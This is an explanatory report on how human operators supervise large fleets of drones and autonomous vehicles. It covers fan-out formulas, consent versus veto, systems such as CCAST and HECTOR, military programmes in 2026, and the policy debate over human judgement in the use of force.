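# How human operators supervise large fleets of drones and autonomous vehicles

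## What supervising a large fleet involves

Drones and driverless cars now do much of their work without anyone at the controls, but people still oversee them from control rooms, field posts and cockpits. These people have many titles, such as ground controller, remote assistant or mission manager, but the core of the job is the same, and the word "operator" covers them all. Operators used to handle one vehicle each. Many now handle several, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held a field exercise with more than 100 robots.

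Fleets of that size change the operator's job because one person cannot keep up with every drone's readings and video. Suppose one operator has 100 drones in the air, and each transmits 20 readings a second, such as position, height, speed, battery charge and motor temperature. Together they transmit 100 × 20 = 2,000 readings a second, or 7.2 million an hour, before any video. An operator who could take in one reading every second would see one in 2,000. Checking each drone's camera for three seconds would take 300 seconds for the whole fleet, and in that time a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres.

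The operator also runs out of time to act. If each of 100 drones needs a person's help for one minute an hour, the fleet needs 100 minutes of help an hour, and the operator has only 60. A more diligent operator would not close that gap, so the vehicles have to manage alone most of the time, software has to choose what the operator sees, and somebody has to find out beforehand whether the arrangement is safe.

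### Fleets, swarms and ways of controlling them

A fleet is any group of autonomous vehicles under common oversight, whether or not they coordinate with each other. One company's robotaxis in a city are a fleet even if the cars exchange no information. A swarm is a fleet whose members coordinate among themselves, so the group's behaviour arises from local interactions. For example, if each drone keeps a set distance from its nearest neighbours, the group spreads evenly over a field without a central computer assigning positions. This makes a swarm harder to oversee in one respect, because a fault in one drone can change what its neighbours do, and the operator cannot predict the group's next move by watching any single member.

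People in the trade use "swarm" loosely, and some apparent disagreements are only about what the word means. Janes, the defence publisher, quotes a Ukrainian officer, Colonel Pavlenko, who reserves "swarming" for AI software that coordinates several drones to strike a target without an operator's involvement. Such software exists, he said, but "it is not combat proven yet". Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems in combat, by which they mean drones that exchange information and divide tasks while an operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. Both statements can be true. The definition of a swarm above covers whether vehicles coordinate among themselves, but not who decides to fire. Pavlenko also gave an example of drones launched in large numbers without coordination. Russian forces try to launch hundreds simultaneously,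 but after 200 kilometres the drones arrive at different times, which gives the defenders time to react.

Operators control vehicles in three main ways, and the number of vehicles one person can handle depends on the method. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. This takes their full attention, so they can drive only one vehicle at a time. It also requires a fast connection, because with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about four metres before the operator's braking takes effect.

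Remote assistance leaves the driving to the vehicle. When a robotaxi stops behind a parked delivery van, for example, it sends an assistance request, a message asking a person for help or confirmation. The operator answers a question or suggests a path around the van, but the car still steers itself and brakes for cyclists. A slow answer holds up the passenger and perhaps the traffic behind, but nobody has to steer in the meantime. Robotaxi companies such as Waymo staff remote support centres for this work.

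The third way is supervision by goals. The operator tells a group what to achieve and within what limits, and software works out which vehicle does what. Often the order is a tactic, a named group behaviour such as surveying a building, which the operator starts with one command. The number of commands then grows with the number of jobs instead of the number of vehicles, so 100 drones in five groups need five orders to start work. In its slides, AFLCMC, the US Air Force centre that manages aircraft programmes, contrasts the older practice of directly controlling remotely piloted aircraft with "intent-based commands and monitoring", and describes the new drones as "battle managed" in teams, "not flown".

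Commanding drones in groups saves work only in giving orders. An operator can set 100 drones moving with five commands, but each drone can still go wrong separately, and the operator may have to switch at short notice from supervising a group to steering one drone in it.

### Situation awareness and workload

An operator has to know what is going on to step in usefully. Researchers call this situation awareness and commonly divide it into three levels. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) lists them as perceiving the relevant elements, understanding their meaning and anticipating their future state. For example, when a drone is inspecting a tall building, an operator at the first level notices that its battery is at 30%, which is all that an alarm at 30% would provide. At the second level, the operator understands that 30% is not enough to finish the wall and fly home in today's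 wind. At the third, the operator anticipates that the drone will turn back in about four minutes and leave the top floors uninspected.

Workload is the demand that a task places on the operator's mental and physical capacity. When it is too high, requests wait, and the operator skips checks and misses one problem while attending to another elsewhere on the map. Too little work is also harmful. People are poor at watching for rare events, and their attention drifts after an hour at a screen that required no action. They also lose track of what the vehicles have been doing, so when an alarm comes they have to work out the situation from scratch. Automating more of the work can therefore leave the operator with long quiet periods and occasional hard problems that arrive without warning.

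Xu and colleagues describe two failures typical of handovers between machine and person. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which reduced engagement makes the operator slow to intervene. The other is mode error, in which the system behaves contrary to the operator's expectations. For example, an operator may believe that a drone is holding its position for manual control when it is still following its automatic route, and may find out only when the drone moves off.

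Their own experiment gives an idea of where awareness begins to fail. They built a mixed-reality display, using a headset that adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real room. The main element was a miniature three-dimensional model of a building site with the drones moving around it. Six professional drone pilots used the display to oversee simulated building inspections with fleets of up to 15 drones. They could leave a drone on automatic inspection, edit its route or fly it by hand, but they could fly only one by hand at a time while the others carried on alone. The researchers measured awareness with the standard technique of interrupting the task and asking the pilots about its current state.

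The pilots could control and supervise 5 to 10 drones and keep their situation awareness. With more drones, their workload rose, and they stopped following the fleet and instead reacted to exceptions as they came up. The study tested six people in a simulator on well-planned missions around a stationary building, so it can't establish a limit for other work. The change of strategy is probably the more general finding. An operator can oversee 100 drones only by responding to exceptions, and therefore depends on alerts. If the software raises no alert for a problem, the operator will most likely miss it.

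Switching to one drone takes a pilot's attention away from the others. Early versions of the same project's display automatically centred, rotated and zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected, then followed it. This got pilots to the drone faster, but they reported that it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the researchers replaced it with a gentler movement.

### The tasks, in order

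If a city sends the 100 drones mentioned earlier to inspect buildings after an earthquake, much of the work of supervising them happens before the first one takes off.

The city first has to choose which decisions drones can make on their own and which need an operator's permission. It might let a drone turn back on a low battery by itself, but require permission before a drone enters a building. The city then has to decide how many vehicles to assign to each operator. The number one operator can handle at an acceptable level of performance is called fan-out. It depends heavily on neglect time, which is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without the operator's attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

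Average workload is a poor guide to staffing because problems come in clusters. A common-cause failure, such as a software fault or a blackout, affects many vehicles at once. Designers usually give a vehicle a minimal risk condition, a safe state that it enters when it cannot continue. For a car this is often a stop at the roadside, and for a drone it might be a landing on the nearest clear ground. One grounded drone is a small nuisance, but if forty land within the same minute in streets full of rescue crews, a staff sized for the average hour cannot clear them quickly. The city has to decide in advance who will help and how fast.

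Once the drones are flying, the operator needs some idea of what they will do next. One tool for this is the reachable set, which is all the states a vehicle could be in after a given time, given its physical limits. A drone with a top speed of 15 metres a second can travel at most 150 metres in 10 seconds, so it cannot reach a crowd 200 metres away in that time, whatever its software does. Operators use such predictions alongside run-time monitors, which are programs that check during operation whether a vehicle stays within stated limits, such as a maximum height. Some faults can be detected only by comparing vehicles. If 30 drones all drift five metres to the east, each may still be within its own limits, but the common drift suggests a fault in a positioning signal they share.

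A large fleet produces far more information than a person can use, so someone has to design a summary, perhaps a map with one colour per district and a count of the buildings still to do. Any summary leaves out detail, and may leave out something important, such as one drone's cracked rotor. The system therefore also has to choose which drone the operator should look at now and what to ask them. At the same time, it has to manage the operator's workload, because eight questions in one minute are too many even if they are well chosen, and an hour with none causes the problems of underload.

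The last task is to test the people, vehicles and software together. A drone that flies well and an operator who performs well in training can still fail as a team, for instance if the operator has stopped questioning the drone's reports. The aim is calibrated trust, which means that operators rely on the vehicles to the degree that the vehicles are reliable in the current situation. The order of the tasks is only a convenience, because the answer to each affects the others. If testing shows that operators take twice as long as planned on each request, the city has to reconsider the number of drones per person or let the drones make more decisions themselves.

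### Military practice in late 2026

Armed forces are pursuing the supervision of large fleets harder than almost anyone, but their announcements mix demonstrations with routine use. A demonstration shows that a system can work on a chosen day, usually with its developers nearby. In routine use, ordinary crews rely on the system to do their jobs, and problems arise unexpectedly. Most of the American and European systems in the news are still at the demonstration stage.

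The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* describes the principle as supervision by goals, in which one operator manages several aircraft through intent-based commands and concentrates on tactical decisions. The Air Force has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to control them.

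The number of drones each pilot will have is still unclear. Trevithick says proposals so far range from 3:1 to 8:1. The figures have mostly gone up. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, announced 1,000 of the drones, two for each of 500 fighters. By September 2024, Janes reported, he was saying that he had started from three to five per crewed aircraft and that the service was now discussing bigger numbers. In January 2025 an Air Force official said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* that the ratios were turning out larger than expected. The same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive said an F-35 could already control up to eight drones.

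That last figure calls for caution because Lockheed makes the F-35, and because being able to send commands to eight drones from a cockpit doesn't show how well a pilot in combat can direct them. The pilots in the FleetScape experiment coped with 5 to 10 drones, but they were in a simulator and had nothing else to fly.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, raised the same worry on 1 December 2026 at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. He said that operators in general already face too great a mental load to do everything the service needs from them in real time. He said of the connected systems to come, "I think we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick reports that Cropsey wants software to gather and interpret the data from all the sensors, then give the pilot a largely intuitive decision. Cropsey compared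 this to a phone, which is very complex inside and simple to use. The comparison is limited because a phone's owner seldom needs to know why it did something, while a pilot who is responsible for what a drone shoots at needs to know when the simple picture is wrong.

Cropsey wants the errors to happen in simulation first. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, officials will use flight exercises to study both how the aviators respond and how the drones perform, and the experimental unit wants pilots to be able to "debrief" with the autonomy software.

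In January 2026 the Pentagon also opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that is not tied to any one vehicle, which it calls an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, said the software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then directed a partner organisation in the challenge, asked for plain-language commands that state effects, constraints, timing and priorities. He also insisted that the human always understand clearly what the system is doing and why. These two aims are in tension, because a shorter command leaves the software more to decide and then explain.

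On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one person direct different types of unmanned vehicles together, even when they work in different domains, such as air and sea (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). The software is still in development. The announcement gives no number of vehicles per operator and no measure of performance, and the department will publish the results only when the challenge is complete.

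The French company Thales has also begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to put a group of cooperating drones under one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Civil aviation is moving more gradually. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA and the aircraft maker Wisk have simulated one ground operator for three autonomous aircraft on instrument-flight routes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

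Ukraine has put multi-drone control into more routine use. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that carries supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the destination without GPS, which Russian forces jam. The operator sees all of them in one interface, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

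The staggered take-off probably helps the operator as well as the drones. If the operator takes three minutes to fly each drone's last stretch by hand, drones that arrive at least three minutes apart never need the operator at the same time, and ten of them require half an hour of work. If all ten arrived together, nine would have to wait in the air near the front. A central system plans the routes, so this looks more like a fleet under common control than a swarm.

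The Da Vinci Wolves battalion was among the first to use the system regularly, and the ministry credits it with doubling the unit's deliveries within a month. This result is stronger evidence than a trial because the battalion was working under fire. However, it comes from only one unit, and the ministry reporting it wants to expand the technology. The ministry does not give the size of the groups, the number of deliveries before the change or the number of drones lost.

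Fink and Westlake report that software from Swarmer has supported a much larger number of combat missions in Ukraine, more than 100,000 since April 2024. They help develop the software, and they do not say how many of those missions had one person in charge of several drones.

Mission Control, the most widespread Ukrainian system, is used for keeping records. It is part of DELTA, the country's battlefield information platform, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* reports that all corps and force groupings use it. It replaced written reports that could take a busy unit several hours to fill in and send. Units now enter data that appears on a dashboard within minutes. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine has deployed unified drone management system in two months* (2026), the system received more than 150,000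 mission reports between 23 January and 6 March 2026, or about 3,600 a day. Commanders use it to follow missions and plan the next ones, while crews still fly the drones.

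## Dividing decisions between the operator and the vehicles

In the earthquake example, the city first has to sort the drones' decisions into three groups: those a drone can make alone, those where it can propose an action and give the operator a chance to respond, and a few that should wait for a person to decide.

### Consent and veto

A vehicle operating under consent waits for a person to approve an action, while one operating under veto goes ahead unless a person objects in time. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank placed both arrangements on a ten-step scale of automation in 1978. Engineers now often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) uses the first term for a person who approves each action and the second for a person who supervises from a distance and can step in or shut the system down.

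If the operator doesn't respond because they are busy or have lost the radio link, the action waits under consent but goes ahead under veto. Veto saves work because the operator has to respond only to proposals they want to stop, but it is a safeguard only if they have also looked at the proposals they let through.

An operator can veto a drone's proposal only if the drone waits long enough for the operator to deal with it and any proposals ahead of it in the queue. Suppose a drone proposes to leave its assigned street and inspect a collapsed school. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the message, 8 to understand the situation and 2 to decide, and the command takes 1 more to arrive, for a total of 14 seconds. If the drone waits only 10 seconds before it goes, every objection comes too late. A wait of 60 seconds is long enough if the operator is free. It is also just long enough with three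 other proposals ahead in the queue, because the operator deals with this one after 4 × 14 = 56 seconds. With four ahead, it takes 70 seconds, and the drone has already left.

Requiring consent can be just as ineffective if requests arrive faster than the operator can assess them. At 200 requests an hour, the operator has 18 seconds for each, which is enough for a 14-second decision. At 400 an hour, the operator has only 9 seconds, so either a backlog builds up or the operator starts approving requests without understanding them. If the operator does the latter, the log still records 400 human approvals. A supervisor can check whether operators are assessing requests properly by comparing the time they spend on each with the time a proper check takes.

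Some decisions leave no time for either arrangement. Two drones that fly towards each other at 10 metres a second, 60 metres apart, will meet in 3 seconds, so avoiding collisions has to be the vehicles' job. The cost of waiting matters as well as the time. For the earthquake drones, a sensible division might look like this:

| Decision | Time available | If nobody answers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
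| Avoid another drone | 3 seconds | The drones collide | Drone acts alone |
| Fly home on a low battery | A few minutes | The drone comes down in the street | Drone acts alone and informs the operator |
| Leave its street to inspect a school | About a minute | The school waits for its inspection | Veto, with a 60-second window |
| Enter a damaged building | As long as the battery lasts | The drone hovers outside | Consent |

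Requiring the operator's consent suits decisions where waiting does little harm and a mistake is hard to undo, such as when a drone might bring down loose masonry on survivors. If delay does harm and the operator can easily reverse a mistake, it is better to let the vehicle act unless the operator vetoes it.

### Command by tactic in CCAST

An operator with 100 drones can't approve every leg of every flight, so each approval has to cover more. The best-documented example is CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). A team led by Raytheon BBN built it for OFFSET, the DARPA programme on urban swarms that ran the exercise with more than 100 robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system and its final trial, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Printed tags around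 the town stood for clues, civilians, hostile fighters and explosives, and the vehicles had to find and read them.

The team wrote a mission plan beforehand and tried it out in simulation. A plan is a set of tactics, such as surveying a building from outside or exploring its interior. Each tactic starts when the mission begins, when an earlier tactic is completed, or on a signal. Once the crew had set out the vehicles and switched them on, the software matched the available ones to the roles in the plan.

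The operator then loaded the plan and released it in phases, using signals. Each signal started the tactics that were waiting for it. In a typical mission the vehicles first surveyed the buildings, then used the results to locate a target, and finally secured it. During the survey each region of the town had its own signal, which reduced the risk of drones colliding on their way to and from the launch area. Sending a signal is a form of consent, but one signal starts every tactic waiting for it. CCAST also allowed software to send signals, so a signal guarantees a human decision only if the planners have reserved it for a person.

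The operator could also order tactics that were not in the plan. For example, if the vehicles found a clue that pointed to a particular building, the operator could select the building in a virtual-reality display and call the survey tactic, Surveil. A central program, the dispatcher, then searched for nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Surveying the outside of a building required a set number of drones with forward-facing cameras, which could read tags on the walls, and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The dispatcher sent the drones their instructions, and each drone planned its own route, climbed above the rooftops, flew to the building and descended. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take over. Drones that finished flew home and landed, while ground robots waited where they were for another assignment.

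In this example the operator decided what to do and where, and software decided everything else, including which vehicles went. The operator could also control part of the vehicle selection, because CCAST allowed orders to specify vehicles at three levels.

At the most detailed level, the operator names vehicles by their call signs. This is useful when the operator has information that the software lacks, for instance that one drone has drifted off course all morning, but it takes more time. If each selection takes three seconds, naming six drones takes 18 seconds and naming 100 takes five minutes. Even at this level, the vehicles plan their own routes.

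The operator can instead use a swarm label, and any vehicle with that label accepts the tactic. One selection covers the whole group, but the operator no longer assesses each vehicle, so a drone with a worn battery may set off with the rest.

At the broadest level, the operator leaves a "wildcard" in the order and the dispatcher picks the vehicles. The operator is then less able to predict which drones will move. The closest suitable drones may be the ones the operator wanted to keep in reserve, and the dispatcher has no way to know this from the order. This hardly matters for a routine survey, but it matters more when few vehicles are left or a particular drone is behaving oddly.

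Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title because the operators completed their missions, although the operators' estimated workload sometimes reached overload. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports that one operator directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. Shane Clark, who led the project at Raytheon BBN, said the operator dealt with them "as a collective, not as individuals".

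The exercise showed that one expert, supported by a crew, can make the tactical decisions for more than 100 vehicles. Both operators had helped develop CCAST since 2017, and other people changed batteries, set up the dispatcher and watched the range for stray drones. The exercise also exposed a weakness of relying on a veto. The vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a radio mast and sometimes lost contact. An operator can't stop a drone that is out of contact behind a building, unless it was designed to wait for consent before acting.

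### HECTOR: changing the plan while the fleet works

In CCAST, people wrote the mission plan in advance. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the planning to software and lets the operator change the missions while the robots are working. The system has three layers. In the top layer, the operator makes requests and follows progress. The middle layer divides missions into tasks, forms teams of robots and gives each team a sequence of tasks. In the bottom layer, the robots in each team divide the subtasks, such as individual deliveries, among themselves and adjust as they discover new ones or as targets move.

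The operator can ask the software to add a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. The software turns each mission into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. A mission in the tests was roughly to make a delivery at some point, later survey an area, and wait until the survey was complete before capturing targets. The software uses the formula to work out which tasks may come next, then searches for a good way to divide them among teams.

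The software plans only a few tasks ahead, six in the main tests. Planning fewer would fragment the work, while planning more takes more computing and produces plans that the next change makes useless. The software replans when the teams have finished more than half of the assigned tasks, when the operator changes a mission, or when a team cannot carry out its task. Teams can also get spare robots in case some fail or the task turns out larger than expected. With a margin of 1.2, a team that needs ten robots of one type may have up to twelve.

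If the operator's requests contradict each other, the system stops and prompts the operator to choose between them. In one test, the operator raised the priority of one task while assigning ten robots to another, which left too few robots of that type for the urgent task. The software displayed the conflict, and the operator chose the urgent task. This is a good use of consent because the software can detect that two orders are incompatible but can't determine which one the operator would rather drop.

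All the tests were simulations. In the main one, 80 robots of three types completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 subtasks, in about three minutes. The software computed the first plan in 1.36 seconds, then revised it 12 times, taking at most 0.87 seconds per revision. Wang and colleagues also compared HECTOR with six established methods and two altered versions of HECTOR on a similar problem with 80 robots and 30 tasks. The table gives a selection. Response time is the time from a mission's release to its completion.

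| Method | Longest response (s) | Average response (s) | Average planning time (s) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECTOR | 184.4 | 34.6 | 0.46 | 100 |
| One optimisation over all robots, without teams | 327.8 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 100 |
| Network-flow method | 183.5 | 41.8 | 1.79 | 96 |
| HULK, an earlier system from some of the same researchers | 194.4 | 40.5 | 4.66 | 100 |
| HECTOR with an unlimited horizon | 182.1 | 77.1 | 53.4 | 100 |
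| HECTOR with one task per team at a time | 325.7 | 115.6 | 0.31 | 100 |

HECTOR has the fastest average response of the methods compared, though it is not the best on every measure. The reported response times evidently exclude planning. The version with an unlimited horizon is competitive on longest response, at 182.1 seconds, but its slowest round of planning took 415.8 seconds, more than twice as long as the whole mission. In real use, that version would do far worse than the table suggests, and HECTOR's advantage would be larger.

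The researchers then tried up to 170 robots and 100 tasks, with a 5% or 10% probability of robot failure. The fleet completed every task, and planning still took less than two seconds. But work that arrived over 480 seconds took between 923 and 1,120 seconds to finish. Because the robots fell behind the incoming work, an operator would see a growing backlog that no command could clear quickly.

The tests show much less about the operator. Wang and colleagues report no measurements of workload, errors or understanding. In the three-minute test, the operator made four requests between the 15th and 25th seconds, two of which moved a single robot each. Few people could follow 80 robots and make four sound decisions in ten seconds, and the layers are meant to remove the need to move robots individually.

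HECTOR also lets a team finish a task it has begun, even if the plan changes. This avoids half-finished work, but it means that a cancellation doesn't stop tasks already under way, and none of the four requests is an immediate stop. CCAST had an immediate stop command, which the operator could give to a vehicle directly from a menu. A fleet that can do harm needs such a command as well as a way to edit its plans.

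### Limits for a team of aircraft

A HECTOR operator edits a list of jobs. In the design for GURU, a system for teams of aircraft, the operator sets goals, a general course such as a direct or dispersed approach, and the limits within which the team must stay. Grosvenor and colleagues, who describe the design, work for MSBAI, the company that develops GURU. They divide control into three layers by how fast it has to happen. A slow planning layer deals with courses, areas and roles, a faster layer turns these into short stretches of flight, and a third flies them and reports deviations.

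Fixed rules apply across the layers. They reject a plan if too few aircraft are active or the radio links are inadequate, and they force a fallback when no permitted plan remains. This lets one program block another's plan faster than any operator could. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that learned models may propose actions but must never decide what counts as safe.

Their prototype does not yet meet that standard. Its controller weighs the distance between aircraft against other aims. If arriving on time earns 10 points and passing too close loses 4, the controller will let aircraft pass too close whenever that gets them there on time. A hard limit would forbid this whatever the score. In simulation, the newer of two versions got at least half of the aircraft to their objective in 69.5% of scenarios, up from 56.1% with the older one, but the share of scenarios with a collision also rose,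 from 2.1% to 3.9%. The paper acknowledges this and names a hard limit on separation as the next step.

The company simulated teams of 200 aircraft to measure computing speed, and reports no test of a person supervising them. The collision figures are more useful to designers of such systems. An operator who sets a minimum distance will assume that the aircraft keep to it, and should know if the software can sacrifice that distance for other goals.

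### Human judgement over the use of force

All three systems replace many small approvals with a few large ones. This has few drawbacks in a building survey. When the vehicles are armed, people disagree about whether approving a group's task counts as human judgement over each strike. Suppose that at 10:00 an operator approves a 30-minute task for 20 armed drones in one area. At 10:25 one of the drones detects something that fits its instructions. The operator has never seen this object, and people may have entered the area since the approval.

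The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares this wording with the policies of other allies. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon.

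The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator approves a list of identified targets, but autonomous if the operator approves a task and the software finds the targets. The directive allows autonomous weapons but generally requires senior officials to review them before development and again before use in the field. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and it doesn't specify what level of judgement is "appropriate".

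That text may soon change or may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the president ordered the secretary of defense in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that. It is unclear from public sources whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest that can be quoted with confidence. In July, amid disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions.

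Congress may also put the phrase into law, which would prevent the department from changing it on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, completed on 10 June. The draft also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. Responsibility differs from judgement, though, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody examined.

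People who think it is enough for the operator to approve the task can point out that commanders have always approved an attack, with its purpose and limits, rather than each shot. Their best argument is that the operator may have too little time to judge each request. If 20 drones request approval in the same minute, the operator has three seconds for each, and an hour of careful thought about the task is worth more than 20 hurried approvals.

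Others want a person to decide on every strike. Their best argument is that the lawfulness of a strike depends on who and what is there at that moment, which nobody could have known when the task began. The Ukrainian systems in which an operator confirms each target suggest that this is workable, at least for small groups. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Those who want a person to decide see this as a reason to slow the machines down. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgement, but acknowledges in its title that soldiers also make fatal mistakes.

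The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a position between these two since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can still exercise judgement over a specific attack, and supervision that lets someone intervene in time. This approach's main strength is that it ties approval to facts the operator can check, but even tight limits may be too loose when the situation changes quickly, which is its main weakness.

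CSIS would widen the question to the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and treat that chain as a weapon system. This makes sense because software can shape a decision long before anyone approves it. Clark told Popular Science that vehicles in the CCAST exercise never sent back raw pictures, only notices that a picture showed, for example, a door or a hazard. This saved bandwidth and did no harm in a mock town, but an operator who approved a strike on the basis of such a notice would be relying on the software's label without seeing the picture. Requiring approval for every strike therefore does not by itself ensure that a person judges every strike.

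The number of approvals therefore matters less than what the operator knew and whether it was still true at the moment of the strike. If an operator confirms at 10:00 that nobody is within 200 metres of a target, a person on foot is unlikely to have reached it by 10:02, because walking covers only about 170 metres in two minutes. By 10:30 someone could have walked there from 2.5 kilometres away, so an approval based on the 10:00 check should have expired.

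## Working out how many vehicles one person can supervise

Once the city has settled which decisions the drones can make alone, it can estimate how many drones each operator can handle. The standard estimate, called fan-out, requires measuring neglect time and interaction time.

### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone can inspect walls for 300 seconds before it needs help, and the operator then spends 30 seconds on it. During those 300 seconds, the operator has time to help 300 / 30 = 10 other drones. Counting the first drone as well, the operator can handle 11. With FO for fan-out, NT for neglect time (here 300 seconds) and IT for interaction time (30 seconds), the formula is:

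FO = NT / IT + 1

The idea comes from Olsen and Goodrich at Brigham Young University. Their paper *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy and fan-out to measure how much of a person's attention the robot takes up.

Eleven drones is an upper limit because it leaves the operator no spare time. Helping all 11 takes 330 seconds, and by then the first one needs help again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within 70% would limit the operator to 7 drones, since 70% of 11 is 7.7.

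Switching between drones also takes time. An operator who has just helped a drone at a school might need 15 seconds to work out what another drone across town was doing. This raises the interaction time to 45 seconds and lowers the fan-out to 300 / 45 + 1 = 7.7, or 7 whole drones. If the operator should also be busy no more than 70% of the time, they can supervise only 5. For 100 drones, the city would then need 20 operators instead of the 10 in the original estimate.

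### Testing the formula in a maze

In 2004, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots searching a maze. They divided activity time (how long a robot makes progress after a command) by interaction time. The result differs from the formula above by at most one vehicle, depending on whether a robot keeps working while the operator attends to it.

Some of the first volunteers passed the time and collected their pay, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. Eight people each had to find 10 targets with 18 robots. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a better type bounced off obstacles, and the best type planned a path around the obstacles it could sense. On average, people kept 1.5 of the simple robots moving at once, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planning ones. The controls were the same for all three types, so if the formula was right,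 the effort per robot should have been the same. The researchers calculated this effort from the other two measurements and found that it hardly varied.

Fan-out also depended on the surroundings and the display. In a maze with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 planning robots moving. In the original maze, with a smaller display that they had to scroll, they kept only 4.0 moving.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times faster, the robots hit obstacles sooner, and the average number moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6. But 1.6 fast robots cover almost twice as much ground as 4.4 slow ones. Similarly, a city that slowed its drones could increase the number each operator supervises but inspect fewer buildings.

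Olsen and Wood also found that neglect time is hard to measure. They first timed how long robots ran unattended before getting stuck, but the times were much too high. In actual use, people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead, or gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built this into a new model that separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long the operator thinks it can. If a drone can work for 300 seconds but a nervous operator checks it after 120, the operator can handle 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 drones instead of 11. An operator who expects the drone to last 600 seconds still can't handle more than 11, because it stops after 300. In their experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. A city could therefore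 buy better drones and see little benefit until its operators learned to rely on them.

### Time that vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting for a person, which they divide into three parts. A vehicle waits during the interaction while the operator works out what to do, and the formula already counts this as interaction time. It may also wait in a queue while the operator helps another vehicle. Finally, it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. With WQ for waiting in the queue and WSA for waiting unnoticed, the formula becomes:

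FO = NT / (IT + WQ + WSA) + 1

If each drone in the first example waits 20 seconds in a queue and 50 seconds for the operator to notice it, the fan-out falls from 11 to 300 / 100 + 1 = 4.

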